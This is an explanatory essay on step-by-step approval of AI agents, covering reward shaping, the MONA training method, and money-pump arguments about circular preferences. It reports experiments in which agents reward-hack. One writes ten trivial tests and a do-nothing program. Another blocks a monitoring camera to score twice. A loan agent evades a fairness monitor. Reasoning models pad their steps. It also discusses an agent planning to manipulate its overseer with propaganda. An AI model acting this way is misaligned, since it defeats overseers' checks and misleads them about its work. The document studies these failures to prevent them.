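The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards change the agent's total by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever it does along the way. Every policy's total from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best.

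A dog trainer could use this by giving the dog a point for every tile it moves closer to the house and deducting a point for every tile it moves farther away. With no discounting, a lap earns three points and loses three. The dog still needs a reward for entering the house and a punishment for trampling the garden, because the shaping only helps it find the best policy under that reward and punishment.

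Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless we assume more about the environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless too, but that isn't adding a reward.) According to *Reward Shaping*, later researchers extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, so a trainer can revise her view of how promising a state is during the task.

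An overseer whose ratings will be added up should therefore rate how much a step changes the expected outcome, rather than how good things look after it. Otherwise an agent can raise its total by stalling, as it did with the report's headings. Alternatively, Ngo's formula from the previous section converts ratings that already include the future into rewards that an agent can safely add up.

### Summed scores in reasoning models

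Language models that solve math problems write out their reasoning in steps. Some developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step, and then use the scores to train the first model. Standard reinforcement learning methods credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, so the model can raise its total by writing more steps.

A model rewarded with the sum of its step scores can score higher by writing more steps than by solving the problem. For example, a five-step solution whose steps score 0.8 each would total 4, while twenty steps of general reflection that score 0.7 each would total 14 without reaching an answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of behavior in training. Summing the scores made "thinking" steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, and the model learned to write only thinking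 steps without solving the problem.

To fix this, they credit each step with the lowest score from that step onward, rescaling the scores so that the sum equals the minimum. The five-step solution now gets 0.8 and the reflection gets 0.7. In the training example they examined, this made all the steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first incorrect step.

Adding steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer helps. But the model can still get a higher score by avoiding a difficult step. If the solution needs one doubtful step that scores 0.6, the reflection again scores higher. Because the minimum depends only on the worst step, it also misses problems caused by the combination of steps. If the homeowner rates each of her thirty kitchen upgrades at 0.7, the lowest score is 0.7 whether she accepts three of them or all thirty.

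### MONA

The researchers at Google DeepMind who developed MONA stopped adding up the rewards altogether. Their agent learns the policy

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\big[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forward-looking approval. This is close to Christiano's proposal, with an immediate reward added. Ordinary RL would also include the rewards from every later step.

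*MONA* aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The paper defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total. For example, a burglar might disable an alarm on Monday and break in to steal jewels on Tuesday, when neither act would get him the jewels by itself.

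The paper's main theorem is about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. The researchers drew a cause-and-effect diagram for each training method. In these diagrams, an agent has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through the quantity, to something that training maximizes.

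Ordinary RL training maximizes later rewards as well as the present one. Because each action affects all the states that follow, the agent has an incentive to control those states and their rewards. Under MONA, only the reward and approval for the present action count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those and the state its action immediately produces. The burglar therefore has no reason to disable the alarm on Monday unless someone approves of that on Monday.

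Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer's approval of the current step, for example by making the step look more useful than it is. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model that acquired goals in some other way might still pursue a long plan. And an agent could take the first step of a hack by accident if that step earned approval for other reasons.

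A longer planning horizon does not always earn more reward. The paper gives a small decision problem where an agent that considers only one step earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted agent did better because the step with the best immediate payoff happened to be the best in the long run too.

### Tests that were correct but useless

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code.

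The researchers trained agents on 649 problems using ordinary RL or MONA, with ten runs of each. Because the model was already good at problems like these, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary RL, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it.

After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary RL agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. On a separate set of good tests, the ordinary RL agents did badly and the MONA agents did much better, even though the MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training.

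Here two approved steps make a trajectory that nobody wants, even though the ten tests are all correct and the program passes every one. MONA prevented this by removing the agent's incentive to choose easy tests. They earned no more approval than hard ones, and the later reward for passing them didn't count toward the first step. MONA didn't improve the judge, which would still have approved ten copies of an easy test.

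### Blocking the camera

Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, has longer trajectories. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can avoid this by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per move, and the game lasts at most 50 moves.

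For approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each state would be to an agent that always behaved as intended. With this exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating. They also started one set of runs with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop.

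When the researchers removed approval entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval. So the short horizon prevents the hack, while the approval makes the agent useful. The exact approval assumes a great deal, though, because the researchers derived it from a policy that already did the whole task correctly. Every rating therefore took the right continuation into account.

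In a third experiment, on simulated loan applications, ordinary RL produced an agent whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but MONA did not. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

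### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer can base approval on a forecast, a simulation or what actually happens. The DeepMind researchers describe six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task after this step | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out herself |
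| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | She can approve only what she can see the point of |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without telling her it comes from a trick |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and looks at the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
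| She lets the AI system finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the AI system finish the task for real and repeats the calculations of ordinary RL | This is ordinary RL again |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It assumes that the agent will continue in its own way, while the first option assumes that the overseer will take over. The first option is the safest against hacking, but it can still produce poor work, as it did for the clock restorer, whose clock kept stopping.

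The options lower in the table seem attractive because they replace her guesses with evidence. A MONA experiment tested one of them. A frozen model, which no longer learned, finished the task, and its result served as the approval for the agent's first step. With this form of approval, multi-step reward hacking came back.

The programming task shows why this could happen. Suppose an overseer judges the agent's tests by asking a frozen model to write a program and counting how many of the tests that program passes. Ten copies of an easy test would earn a very high rating. The agent still considers only its present step, but the overseer has included the later reward in that step's rating. The agent can learn what the frozen model will do and exploit it, so it doesn't need to cooperate with its future self.

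Overseers who rate an AI system's actions without looking at the results may reward flattery. *MONA* notes that Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed addressing this by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an action before they rate it. A flattering answer is a single bad step that looks good at the time, and seeing its outcome can expose the problem. But a multi-step hack works by making the outcome look good, so seeing the outcome can mislead overseers. The DeepMind researchers would rather avoid using outcomes and address flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for evaluating individual answers.

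### Learning the approval from examples

Developers would have to train a model to predict an overseer's approval, since no one can calculate it exactly for most real tasks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the game with the camera.

Heath first checked the original results using data the DeepMind team had released. Under ordinary RL, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This check confirmed what the team had reported, but it didn't independently repeat the experiment because the data came from the original training runs.

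Heath then trained two simple models on examples of play, one to predict the probability that an action was part of intended behavior and the other to predict the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The training runs were very short, so these figures are weak evidence of what learned approval could eventually achieve. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, and that longer training could bring back either the intended behavior or the hacking.

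The learned approval also had an advantage that a real overseer might lack, because training a model to recognize hacks requires someone who knows which examples are hacks. The original MONA agents were trained without such help, and the method is attractive mainly because it can work even when the overseer wouldn't recognize a hack. A harder test would train the approval model on the ratings of an overseer who misses the camera trick.

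### A novel approved one paragraph at a time

Richard Ngo criticized this approach in 2020, several years before the MONA experiments, partly because it makes actions harder to evaluate. If an agent sends an email, an overseer who can't wait for the reply has to decide at once whether the email was good. Ordinary RL can wait and base the reward on the reply. Ngo thought that giving this up would make agents much less capable, and he doubted that it would make them much safer.

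His main example is an agent that writes bestselling novels. It must submit one paragraph at a time, and the overseer approves each one before seeing the next, so that the agent has no reason to plan a long manipulation. Suppose it still plans a good novel that, as a whole, contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If she predicts it in enough detail, she will in effect read the propaganda, and it may win her over. If it does, she rates the first paragraph slightly higher, which reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate her.

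Predicting that propaganda is coming, without working out what it will say, may not be enough. The propaganda could be part of what makes the book a bestseller, so she would have to analyze it to know how good the plan is. If she can't predict the book in that much detail, she can't reward any plan that depends on such details, including good ones. For example, an agent that builds a rocket has to make the right nuts and bolts months in advance, and she has to see why it needs those particular ones. Ngo allowed that useful plans might survive a vaguer prediction than manipulative plans do, but he thought this unlikely because engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

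Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with much of this, including that judging steps in advance is a handicap and that an agent trained on single steps may still think far ahead. But he argued that mistakes in approval tend to be less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, but people rarely approve of catastrophic steps. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went around in circles because the game rewarded it for circling. A person judging each move would never have approved of this.

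Ngo replied that the danger returns as soon as approval becomes useful. If an overseer approves of whatever leads to the most berries, and gaining power leads to more berries, she will approve of steps that gain power. Shah said the overseer would object when she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo answered that an overseer who noticed this behavior could also punish it with a reward function. They disagreed about how people decide what to approve. Ngo thought overseers would have to predict and judge the consequences, at least if they wanted a highly capable agent. Shah thought people often rely on habits and rules of thumb, and he expected overseers to have AI assistance that kept them ahead of the agents they were training.

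Another participant, Alex Turner, argued that a dangerous plan would need many more or less independent approvals. Ngo denied that they were independent, since the overseer asks the same question about every step. I don't think asking whether the approvals are independent can give a general answer, because that depends on the overseer's mistakes.

A rater's random errors are unlikely to favor the same plan at every step, but her errors will all favor the same plan if she has a blind spot or if the predicted propaganda has already persuaded her.

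The MONA experiments don't settle the dispute. In the programming task, the judge rated the tests without predicting the program that would follow, so it didn't face the novel overseer's problem. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval, so nobody had to predict anything. The experiment with the frozen model does support Ngo's passing warning that if the overseer looks at the whole trajectory before rating its steps, a successful manipulation will earn approval for every step that led to it.

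### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent a single bad step that earns a high rating. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes the ten test inputs and returns the expected answer to each, without solving the general problem. This hack takes only one step, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive for it. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

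Some bad steps are easy to undo. In a discussion of the paper, Shah imagined an agent booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". At the next step she can approve going back, and since she can see the earlier steps, she probably won't make the same mistake again. The agent wastes a few clicks but gets the table. This works because the agent can go back, which it couldn't do after sending an email or paying a deposit.

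MONA also gives up some performance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move so strange that top players first took it for a blunder. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. The same restriction keeps the agent away from harmful plans that nobody understands. The researchers thought this trade was unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and correct. They recommended it for cases where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

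MONA does not guarantee that the overseer will endorse the whole trajectory. The paper's proof that MONA can find the best policy assumes that reward plus approval equals the optimal Q-value, in which case step-by-step approval already adds up to approved behavior overall.

The kitchen upgrades don't count as a multi-step reward hack under the paper's definition, because the homeowner approves of each upgrade by itself. A builder trained with MONA on her ratings would have no incentive to work toward a $24,000 bill. He would still install all thirty upgrades, because at each step she prefers the kitchen with the next upgrade to the kitchen without it.

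## Circular preferences and money pumps

The homeowner's approvals took her further from the kitchen she wanted. An overseer with circular preferences can instead approve every change and end up back where she started, having paid for each one.

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also give her contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title matters more to her than an extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to her than the better title. The dean hints that for $20 he could change her contract to C, and she pays. She then pays $20 to change C to B, and another $20 to change B back to A. She has her original contract again but is $60 poorer,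 and the dean is ready to offer her C once more. The example goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, where the argument first appeared, as Levy notes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014).

Suppose the professor leaves the negotiation to an AI agent that takes whichever step she would rate highest. If she rates each swap by comparing the new contract with the one she holds, the agent accepts all three offers. She loses the $60 even though the agent predicts her ratings perfectly and her ratings are sincere.

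### Ratings of contracts and ratings of changes

Like Jay with his three jobs, she would have been safe if she had given each contract one number and kept to it. For a 2025 article in *Mind*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson drew a staircase in which landing A looks higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Nobody could build this staircase, because each landing can have only one height. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the drawing.

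Ratings of changes don't have this protection. Let $d(X,Y)$ be her rating of the change from $X$ to $Y$. If she works it out from a fixed value $v$ for each contract, then $d(X,Y)=v(Y)-v(X)$, and her ratings for the dean's three swaps add up to

$$[v(C)-v(A)]+[v(B)-v(C)]+[v(A)-v(B)]=0.$$

If the ratings measured changes in fixed values, they would add up to zero around the loop, so they couldn't all be positive. (The same cancellation makes Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards harmless.) The professor's ratings are all positive, so they don't come from fixed values. An overseer can test herself by asking what she would pay for each change in a loop. If the professor would pay up to $30, $40 and $50 for the three swaps, the total is $120 instead of zero.

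Ratings can also depend on which options are on offer. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), treats a preference between two options as a judgment about which to choose when only those two are available. If all three contracts were available, the professor might happily settle on B as a compromise. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still make a reasonable choice from the full set, and vicious if she can't. The dean can exploit even a benign cycle, because he shows the professor only two contracts at a time. An overseer who approves or rejects one proposed change is in the same position, since she compares only the change and the status quo.

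People can arrive at circular preferences by following sensible rules. Rabinowicz retells an example from Schumm about three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. A shopper who can't tell very similar shades apart compares the boxes color by color. She prefers one box to another if it has a better shade of one color and she sees no difference in the other two. The second box beats the first on blue, the third beats the second on green, and the first beats the third on red. An overseer who rates steps against a checklist, and ignores differences too small to notice, could form circular preferences in the same way without being careless.

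### Looking ahead

The professor considered each swap without looking ahead to the next. If she didn't know what was coming, her loss may show only that the dean knew more than she did. The loss counts against her preferences only if she knew all the offers in advance. But then, as Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986, she could look ahead and refuse to complete the cycle.

Looking ahead means working backward from the last choice, as the clock restorer did with her ratings. Decision theorists call this backward induction. At the third offer, she would pay to change B to A, because she prefers A to B even at an extra $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A after paying $60 in total, while refusing it would leave her with C after paying $20. She prefers C, so she would refuse. This means that accepting the first offer gets her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping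 A, her original contract, so she accepts it.

Looking ahead protects her here only because the dean gives up when she refuses. In 1997, Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on people who look ahead. In it, the dean makes three offers in total, and if she refuses one, his next offer is the same.

She accepts the last offer, whatever it is, because she prefers the new contract and no more offers follow. At the offer before that, she knows she will accept the last one, so refusing now would only mean one fewer swap overall. Each extra swap gets her a contract she prefers even after paying for it, so she accepts this offer too. At the first offer, accepting leads to three swaps and leaves her with A for $60, while refusing leads to two and leaves her with B for $40. She prefers A for $60, so she makes all three swaps knowing what will happen.

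This version's weakness is that its calculation assumes she would choose rationally at every later point, even points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would start behaving oddly and get stuck with C, but if she refused it, she would go on to get B. She prefers B, even at the higher price, so she should refuse. The odd behavior would then follow only an irrational acceptance, and someone who has just chosen irrationally may well do so again. Her expectations are therefore consistent with her being rational now, and the argument doesn't show that rationality requires her to make the first swap.

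### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a setup in which the dean asks for money at the beginning and any acceptance ends the negotiation.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay $20 to keep A, with no more offers | A, minus $20 | She gets the second offer |
| Second: swap A for B, free of charge | B | She gets the third offer |
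| Third: swap A for C, free of charge | C | A |

At the third offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays the dean for the contract she already holds. She could keep it for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she knows she would otherwise approve the second offer and end up with B.

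To see why this argument needs weaker assumptions, suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. She then reaches the second offer without having done anything irrational, so we can expect her to keep choosing well. If refusing the second offer is also rational, she would take C at the third. But then refusing the second offer is a mistake, since she could have had B. So she would take B at the second offer, which makes refusing the first offer a mistake, since she could have had A minus $20.

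This proof requires no assumption about what she would do after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also consider whether accepting and refusing might both be irrational, and answer that accepting is clearly rational if she expects to take B after refusing.

The pump can cost her much more. Suppose that, however much she has already paid, she will pay one more cent to move to the contract she prefers. The dean can then line up about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A. A longer circle of preferences doesn't protect her, because the dean can add an offer for each extra option.

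In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024), Gustafsson restated the argument in the shortest words he could, noting that the point had "not quite caught on yet". He cited a 2020 book by Sergio Tenenbaum and a 2022 book chapter by Johann Frick.

The result shows that an overseer cannot always make her approvals add up by predicting her later ratings. The clock restorer had a fixed ranking of outcomes, so working backward was enough to correct her first rating. The professor can predict every later rating correctly and still give the highest rating to paying $20 for nothing. With her approval, her agent pays the $20, although she would rather have A than A minus $20.

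One might reply that the free contract was never really available to her, because she couldn't make herself refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational at that point, given her preferences, but he blames the preferences because their circular structure prevents her from getting the free contract.

### If nobody is trying to exploit her

Most people will never meet a dean like this, but Gustafsson argues that the likelihood of the situation doesn't matter. In his view, preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. This may settle what rationality requires, but an overseer also wants to know how much she is likely to lose, which his argument isn't meant to address.

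The standard pump works even if nobody intends to exploit the professor. She would lose just as much to a personnel office that charged an honest $20 fee for each change of contract. When one party approves and another acts, the agent can supply the offers itself. It isn't trying to take her money, but if it searches for the step she would rate highest, it will always find a swap she rates above keeping her current contract. An overseer of such an agent should therefore expect loops more often than if they arose only when someone set out to exploit her.

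The Upfront Money Pump is harder to run into by accident, because someone has to sell her what she already has. A fee for locking in a contract early could have the same effect. But the loops she meets in ordinary work are more likely to resemble the standard pump, and looking ahead does protect her from those if no more offers follow a refusal.

Economists measure how inconsistent a person's purchases are by calculating how much an imaginary trader could profit from them. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper spends 11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. When prices change, she spends 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. Each time, she passes up a cheaper basket that she chooses on the other occasion. A trader could buy each basket when she passes it up, for 15 in total, and sell it to her when she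 wants it, for 20 in total. His profit of 5 measures her inconsistency. An overseer could measure the loops in her own approvals in the same way and concentrate on those with the largest losses.

### Remembering earlier swaps

A person with circular preferences could also remember which contracts she has given up and refuse any swap that would return her to one of them with less money. In the standard pump, the professor starts with A, so she would accept C, accept B, and then refuse A, having spent $40. Under the same policy, she would have ended with A if she had started with C, and with C if she had started with B. The policy limits her losses, but the contract she ends up with depends on which one she started with, not on what she values.

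A record of past swaps doesn't help her in the Upfront Money Pump, because she hasn't made any when the dean asks for his $20. She would need a rule about the whole set of offers. Gustafsson considers one called self-regulation, under which she avoids, if she can, any choice that could lead through permitted steps to a result she wouldn't have picked from the complete list. She would never pick A minus $20 from a list that also contains A, so she refuses the first offer and ends up with B.

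Gustafsson has two replies. The first is that the reasoning for paying still applies to her, since refusing leads to B and she prefers A minus $20. The second is another money pump. Suppose she holds a ticket that will give her A, B or C with equal chances. For $20, the dean will leave her alone. Otherwise, after the draw, he will offer to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it, for $40. If her preferences are strong enough, she will accept the swap whichever contract she draws. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore gives her the same equal chances of A, B and C, but costs her $40. She wouldn't have picked either result from the complete list, because keeping the ticket for free is better than both. Self-regulation can't rule out both, so she pays the $20.

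Someone who could make a plan and keep to it would refuse both offers and lose nothing. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the outcomes still available. Many readers find this assumption the hardest part of the argument to accept, because it requires people to ignore their past decisions.

An agent acting on the overseer's behalf can easily remember every swap, but its memory helps only if it changes her ratings. Even if the agent knows that a step will complete a loop, it will take that step if it predicts that she will rate it highest. She has to see the history of swaps when she rates, including the running bill, which the homeowner never looked at while approving upgrades.

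### Describing outcomes more finely

The professor might object that the full description of the dean's offer is "A minus $20 when she could have had A for nothing," and she may like that less than B. If so, she has no reason to pay. As *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, the money-pump argument assumes that a person's past trades don't affect whether she wants the next one.

Sometimes a finer description is clearly right. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but the person thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes, and the person ranks the four outcomes consistently.

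If people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, any behavior can look consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. He thinks a rational person could care about cowardice, but not about whether she once had the chance to keep A for free. This is open to doubt, since people who regret a bad bargain seem to care about having had such a chance.

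An overseer has a practical reason, too, to limit how finely she distinguishes outcomes. If she treats every possible history as a separate outcome, she can give each one a fixed number and never contradict herself, but this is as trivial as maximizing the total that Ngo's formula produces, which any set of ratings does. She also becomes hard to predict, because no two histories are exactly alike and an agent can't tell which of her past ratings apply to the next step. She would do better to add only particular facts to the description of an outcome, such as the total spent so far and whether she has already turned down the same thing at a lower price.

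### Why approving one step at a time makes it worse

Rabinowicz has long accepted that people with circular preferences can be exploited, but doubted that this makes them irrational. His reason is that we can judge a preference by its grounds as well as its effects. The shopper with the ornaments has a reason for each of her three comparisons, and losing money to a trader doesn't make those reasons bad. His 2020 paper with Gustafsson leaves open whether being exploitable makes such people irrational.

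Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps give people a reason to avoid circular preferences if they are going to decide things one at a time. A person with circular preferences who decides this way can be exploited, even if she predicts her later decisions. She can't be exploited if she makes all her decisions together, by choosing a whole course of action. But this is often hard over a long period, because it means comparing complicated plans and then keeping to one.

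This advice applies directly to step-by-step approval. An overseer who rates each step separately has chosen a way of deciding in which circular preferences lead to losses. That gives her a good reason to remove them, or at least to stop her agent from acting on them, whether or not they are irrational.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou offers a different safeguard. *Better than* (2019) argues that even if a rational person's preferences can run in a circle, we can still hold that the relation "better than" does not. As Thoma (2024) explains, Andreou also thinks a rational agent shouldn't end up in a worse category, by her own appraisal, than she could have reached. If the professor considers all three contracts good, she may accept any of them. But if a large enough bill would turn a good contract into a bad one, she has to stop swapping before the bill gets that large. An overseer could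 follow this rule by asking whether the whole result so far is still good, as well as whether the next change is an improvement. The rule wouldn't stop the professor from wasting $60, though, if A minus $60 were still good.

A trader can exploit an overseer that consists of several people even if none of them has circular preferences. Rabinowicz gives the example of a married couple with shared savings. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can sell her Y in exchange for X, sell him Z in exchange for Y, and then sell her X in exchange for Z, taking a small payment each time. Two supervisors who take turns approving an agent's steps could lose money in the same way, even if each gives every option one fixed rating.

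A single overseer can also lose money without having circular preferences. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) discuss people who prefer betting on known odds. Suppose one urn contains half red balls and half black, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Such a person would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color she has to bet on. Her ranking of bets can be complete and transitive both before and after she learns something new. But Elga and Gustafsson prove, under mild assumptions, that there is a question whose answer will turn her against a bet she now prefers, whatever the answer is. If someone will tell her the answer and then let her switch bets, she will pay a small sum now to avoid hearing it. She could have kept her bet for free by hearing the answer and declining to switch.

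## Steps too small to reject and options that cannot be ranked

The professor's loop had only three swaps, so anyone who read them could see what went wrong. A loop of preferences can also have a thousand steps, each too small to feel.

The standard example comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1000. Each step up adds so little current that she can't feel the difference, but she can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and some settings are excruciating. Once a week she can compare all the settings. She then goes back to the one she was at and decides whether to move up by one. If she does, she gets $10,000 but can never permanently return to a lower setting.

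Suppose an agent turns the dial for her, raising it whenever she would rate that above leaving it alone. At setting 400, she compares 401 with 400. They feel the same and 401 pays $10,000 more, so she approves. She never has to compare 401 with 0. After a thousand weeks she has $10 million, is in agony, and would gladly give all the money back to be at 0 again.

Nobody could find the bad approval by checking the self-torturer's approvals one at a time. If she had withheld any one of them and given the rest, the dial would now be at 999, which feels the same as 1000 and pays $10,000 less. She also had enough information, because she could try setting 1000 in the first week. The homeowner could have added up her invoices, but the self-torturer seems to have nothing to add up, because she can't feel the extra pain at each step.

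If she predicted her own later choices, she would stop somewhere, but not for a good reason. Her stopping point would depend on settings she would never reach. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she prefers the lower of two settings if they are at least 150 apart, and otherwise prefers the higher one. Working backward from the top, she would advance from any setting between 851 and 999, because she would rather end at 1000. She would stop at 850 and, by the same reasoning, at 700, 550, 400, 250 and 100, so if she starts at 0 she ends at 100. If the dial went up to 1040, she would end at 140 instead. The calculation also assumes that she would choose sensibly at 700 after failing to stop at 100, which is the kind of assumption that weakened Rabinowicz's money pump.

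### Plans, vague goals and categories

Quinn thought that she should decide in advance where to stop, and then do so. White (2017) calls this the most common approach, and notes that its defenders disagree about what makes such a plan reasonable and why she shouldn't revise it as she goes. White considers the approach incomplete. One difficulty is that the choice at the planned stopping point looks like every other choice. If she plans to stop at 200, at 200 she can still have $10,000 for a change she can't feel. Her ratings will stop the agent there only if she rates departing from the plan as bad in itself.

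Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, trace the puzzle to the self-torturer's goal. In their version, she receives $100,000 for each step. They present the puzzle as a conflict between plausible claims: she would take the money if offered only two neighboring settings, whichever two they were; at some setting she would pay to go back to 0; and neither preference is irrational. Orthodox choice theory has to reject the last claim because it rules out circular preferences.

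They compare her goal of avoiding extreme pain with the goal of writing a book. Writing a book takes a great many moments of work, and skipping any one of them wouldn't prevent the book from being written. At many of those moments, the writer would rather do something else. If she gave in every time, there would be no book, and she would prefer working at all of those moments to that outcome. On their view, she is permitted to work even when something else would be best at that moment, and she needs to use that permission often enough to finish the book. She can do this without a plan that says when to work.

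Permitting a step is not enough to make an approval-directed agent take it. If the self-torturer wants the agent to stop, she must at some setting rate stopping above advancing, even though she thinks advancing is better when she considers that choice alone.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the puzzle may be just the ancient paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never turns a collection of grains into a heap, so it seems that adding any number of grains never could. Everyone agrees that this reasoning is wrong, but they disagree about where the mistake is. If the self-torturer reasons this way, her case gives no special reason to revise the theory of choice.

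Andreou's rule against ending up in a needlessly bad category applies here too. In her 2023 book *Choosing Well*, she argues that whichever setting the self-torturer ends up with, there is another she likes more, but she can avoid ending up with a terrible setting when fantastic ones were available. Showing restraint means stopping at a setting even though the self-torturer prefers the next one up.

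### Whether neighboring settings really are alike

Other philosophers think the self-torturer is mistaken about some of her steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which she has a trial period and describes the pain at each setting many times, in varying order. Since she describes the pain at 0 and 1000 very differently, how often she uses a given description must change somewhere between neighboring settings. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that she should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and that at some point the money will no longer make up for the added pain.

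*Money-Pump Arguments* describes another way to tell apart things that seem identical. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. They can then tell one lump from two by comparing each with three. The self-torturer could do the same in her weekly trials. If setting 90 is the first that feels worse than 0, she has found a difference between 89 and 90.

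Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that she has to care about such differences, because she may care only about how she feels now. They also describe a case with no hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, and the smoker enjoys each one equally. Every choice is then the same trade, so there is no tipping point. A smoker with fixed values who accepts the first cigarette should accept them all, yet many people would happily smoke one but refuse a lifetime of smoking.

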